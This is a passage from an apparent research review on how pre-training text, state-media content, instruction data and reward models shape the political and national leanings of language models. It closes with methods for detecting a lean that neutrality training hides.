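| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
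| Preference examples | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Post-training data has less political content than pre-training text, but that content is more one-sided. The classifiers used to measure this could be biased themselves. When checked against human labels on news articles, they identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may have understated the imbalance. A separate count of articles from left- and right-leaning news outlets in three of the pre-training datasets showed an imbalance in the same direction.

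The researchers then compared the stance of each dataset with the stance of the model trained on it, across eight policy issues such as migration and social welfare. The correlation was 0.91 to 0.92 for the OLMo base model and rose to 0.96 after instruction tuning. It was 0.88 for Falcon and a statistically insignificant 0.66 for Pythia.

These correlations can't show that a particular dataset caused a particular lean. The four pre-training datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model's stances would probably match a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well as one it was. Ceron and colleagues also describe the link as an association rather than a cause.

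They found the lean in the base model, while Bladon and Bent found base models to be nearly neutral. Both findings may be right, because their study measured opinions on policy and Bladon and Bent's measured preferences between countries. A model could learn policy opinions mainly from web text and country preferences mainly in post-training. None of the eight policy issues concerns praise or blame for a country, so the left-leaning text in the table isn't evidence of hostile text.

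### State media in the training text

To establish a cause, researchers have to change the training text. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *State media control influences large language models*, as part of six linked studies of how governments that control the press might influence models through the web.

They first searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for documents that shared long stretches of text with state-scripted newspaper articles or material from a Communist Party study app. They found 3.1 million matches, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, between 3% and 24% matched. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most would remain if those sites were blocked. OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial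 models could also complete 3% to almost 10% of the phrases most typical of state media, which suggests that those companies had trained on similar text.

The researchers took Llama 2 13B, which was trained on relatively little Chinese text, and continued its pre-training on Chinese documents. They trained one version on state-scripted news, another on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on random web pages. All three then went through ordinary English-language post-training. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had smaller effects. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on web pages answered yes, while the version trained on scripted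 news called it a democracy.

This is good evidence that pre-training text can change a model's stance towards a government, and that the change can survive post-training. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, because the scripted articles came at the end of pre-training, in a language the model barely knew, and probably had more influence than they would in a much larger mix of training text.

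Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking questions in two languages. Human raters judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to the Chinese government than its English ones 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. The researchers also compared answers for 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its language's speakers. Answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government than English answers where the press was less free. According to *State Media Influences LLM Responses*, a summary of the research, Claude 3 Sonnet's local-language answers were more favourable than its English ones 75% of the time for countries with the least press freedom and 54% of the time for those with the most.

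So models treat restrictive governments more kindly in those governments' own languages. This doesn't mean that models favor them over free ones, because each comparison is between two answers about the same country. The Oversight Board found that models were no kinder to restrictive governments, but it made all its requests in English, where this effect should be weakest, so its finding is compatible with these results.

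For some countries with a free press, answers were less favourable in the local language than in English. Waight and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that competition between news outlets creates demand for negative news. The United States couldn't be among the 37 countries because most English speakers live elsewhere. But if the same mechanism applies in America, a model could learn to criticise the country from its newspapers without any developer intending it.

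Developers have some control over this text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of the training data, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses other views on certain topics. Such filtering can matter a great deal in languages with little text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

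### One base model, two sets of examples

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) kept the base model fixed and changed the instruction-tuning data. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on either WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of model-generated requests and replies. They saved copies of each model during training and asked every copy 550 questions on 11 topics. GPT-4o classified the replies as supportive, neutral or opposed.

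On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral reply by 38 percentage points, and the change was nearly complete after 9% of the training. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets, in which 72.3% of WildChat's relevant examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

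These datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold political views. WildChat's neutrality probably comes from GPT-3.5, which often gave cautious replies. Training on shared data can therefore make one company's model cautious in the same way as another's. Supportive replies were common across topics in Alpaca, so they may partly reflect a general tendency to agree.

Preference training usually changed the models' stances much less. In the two public preference datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used, the preferred and rejected replies mostly differed in style, so the datasets contained little information about politics. To test whether preference training could change a stance at all, the researchers created 9,453 pairs of replies that took opposite sides. Training models to prefer the supportive replies raised support for immigration by 53 points with direct preference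 optimisation, a common method. Another method, which penalises the model for moving far from its starting point, barely changed that support.

This weakens the America First Policy Institute's argument about the people who rate replies, at least for data like this. Raters with strong political views can't pass those views on to a model if the replies they compare take the same position. The commercial developers' private data may contain replies whose positions differ more.

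Other kinds of bias seem to depend more on pre-training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers swapped the instruction data of two base models, OLMo and T5. The resulting models' cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) resembled those of models with the same base more than those of models with the same instruction data. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), a small OLMo model scored nearly the same on a test of social stereotypes after instruction tuning (0.591) and at the end of post-training (0.594). Valuing Americans less than other people may be more like a stereotype than a policy opinion, so evidence about where policy opinions come from may not apply to it.

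### Scoring the reward models

In preference training, developers often use a reward model, a model that learns from people's comparisons and then gives any reply a numerical score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for how these scores should ideally change a model. For two possible replies *a* and *b*, it implies that

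new log-odds of *a* over *b* = old log-odds + *β*[*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)],

where *r* is the reward and *β* sets how strongly the training pushes. Suppose a model is equally likely to defend or attack trade unions. If the defence gets a reward 0.5 higher and *β* is 2, the odds become about 2.7 to 1 in its favour. The old log-odds stay in the sum, so any lean in the starting model also remains unless the rewards cancel it.

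This makes it possible to look for a political lean without querying the finished model. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models started further to the right and moved left with fine-tuning. To try to explain this, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used three public reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics, written by GPT-3.5. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores, but on taxes the right-leaning statements scored higher.

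The researchers then trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing the political examples they found in the data. In 11 of 12 cases, the left-leaning statements still scored higher. This fits the argument that accuracy can look like bias, but a language model wrote the statements, and the left-leaning ones may also have been better argued.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, reached a different result with opinion surveys. Elle converted seven reward models' scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The percentages best matched the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. Both studies included UltraRM and a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, but the method might. A reward model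 that hardly distinguishes between the options produces nearly equal percentages, which will best match groups whose members disagree with one another.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so its preferences don't come only from human raters. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models and found that those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about love and relationships. When the researchers trained both kinds on identical data, the gap narrowed but was still present after about 77,000 comparisons, and was mostly gone after roughly 100,000. In another team's reward models, it was still large after more than 630,000. These values aren't partisan, but the experiment shows that a preference that seems to come from raters can originate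 in pre-training.

### What developers say they train for

Anthropic has published some of the character traits it has used to train Claude since early 2024. It uses reinforcement learning to reward replies that better match these traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to "acknowledge and respect the importance of traditional values and institutions" alongside progressive views, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate attempt to make Claude hostile to its own society. OpenAI's promise to keep ChatGPT objective by default also suggests that it isn't trying to make its model hostile. A stated aim doesn't guarantee the result, but Claude's high even-handedness scores suggest that Anthropic's training has had some effect.

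Anthropic also puts its aims into the system prompt on Claude.ai, but businesses that use Claude through the developer interface don't have to follow the same standards. An evaluator who finds a lean on Claude.ai should repeat the test without the system prompt to see how much of the lean comes from the weights.

### How a rule against opinions can hide a lean

Claude tends to discuss perspectives on subjects such as abortion, gun control and immigration without giving a personal opinion. This kind of reticence can make a political lean harder to detect without removing it.

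Suppose a model criticises a country in 60 of 100 replies and defends it in 40. Its developer then trains it to give a balanced answer 80% of the time, whichever side it would have taken. Out of 100 replies, 80 are now balanced, 12 criticise the country and 8 defend it. Scoring the balanced answers as neutral makes the model look milder, just as scoring refusals at the midpoint does, but the model still criticises the country in 60% of the replies that take a side.

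Results from *Whose Side Are You On?* fit this pattern. Instruction tuning raised the share of neutral answers from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. Agreement among Gemma's answers fell from 60.8% to 49.5%, but when the researchers left out neutral and unsure answers, it was almost unchanged, at 67.8% before tuning and 68.2% after. Gemma took sides less often after tuning, but was about as consistent when it did. These figures don't show which side it took, so they can't confirm that a particular lean survived.

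To find a hidden lean, an evaluator can use tasks that the rule doesn't cover, such as choosing ten events for a history lesson on each of two countries. If the model picks mostly shameful events for its developer's country and admirable ones for the other, the rule has only suppressed the model's stated opinions.

### Lean, caution and hostility

There is good evidence that training produces a partisan lean in many models, but no single stage accounts for it. The public training datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning text, the OLMo base model already leans the same way, and instruction tuning can quickly strengthen or mute a stance. Some causes are probably common to the whole industry. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models from five countries and found that the average of the other ten predicted each model's pattern across languages and topics fairly well (mean correlation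 0.61). Developers could arrive at this shared pattern without each making a political decision, by training on similar web text or on the outputs of other companies' models.

The evidence that post-training produces caution is stronger. Bhatia and colleagues produced neutrality by changing only the instruction data, and *Whose Side Are You On?* reports that the share of neutral answers rose in all three model families. Written rules are another plausible cause, but outsiders can't separate their effect from that of the rest of a company's private training.

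There is little evidence that training makes models hostile to their own society, and the most relevant experiments mostly suggest the opposite. In one study, post-training tended to move models towards their developer's side. In another, training on state-scripted Chinese news made a model friendlier to China. But neither study tracked how an American model's treatment of the United States changed between training stages.

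Bladon and Bent suggest using saved copies of a model like OLMo to find which stage of training is responsible. An evaluator could give each copy identical scenarios about the United States and several comparable countries. If the score for the United States fell during instruction tuning while the other countries' scores stayed level, the evaluator could repeat that stage from the base model without the examples that mention the United States. If the score still fell, those examples were not the cause.
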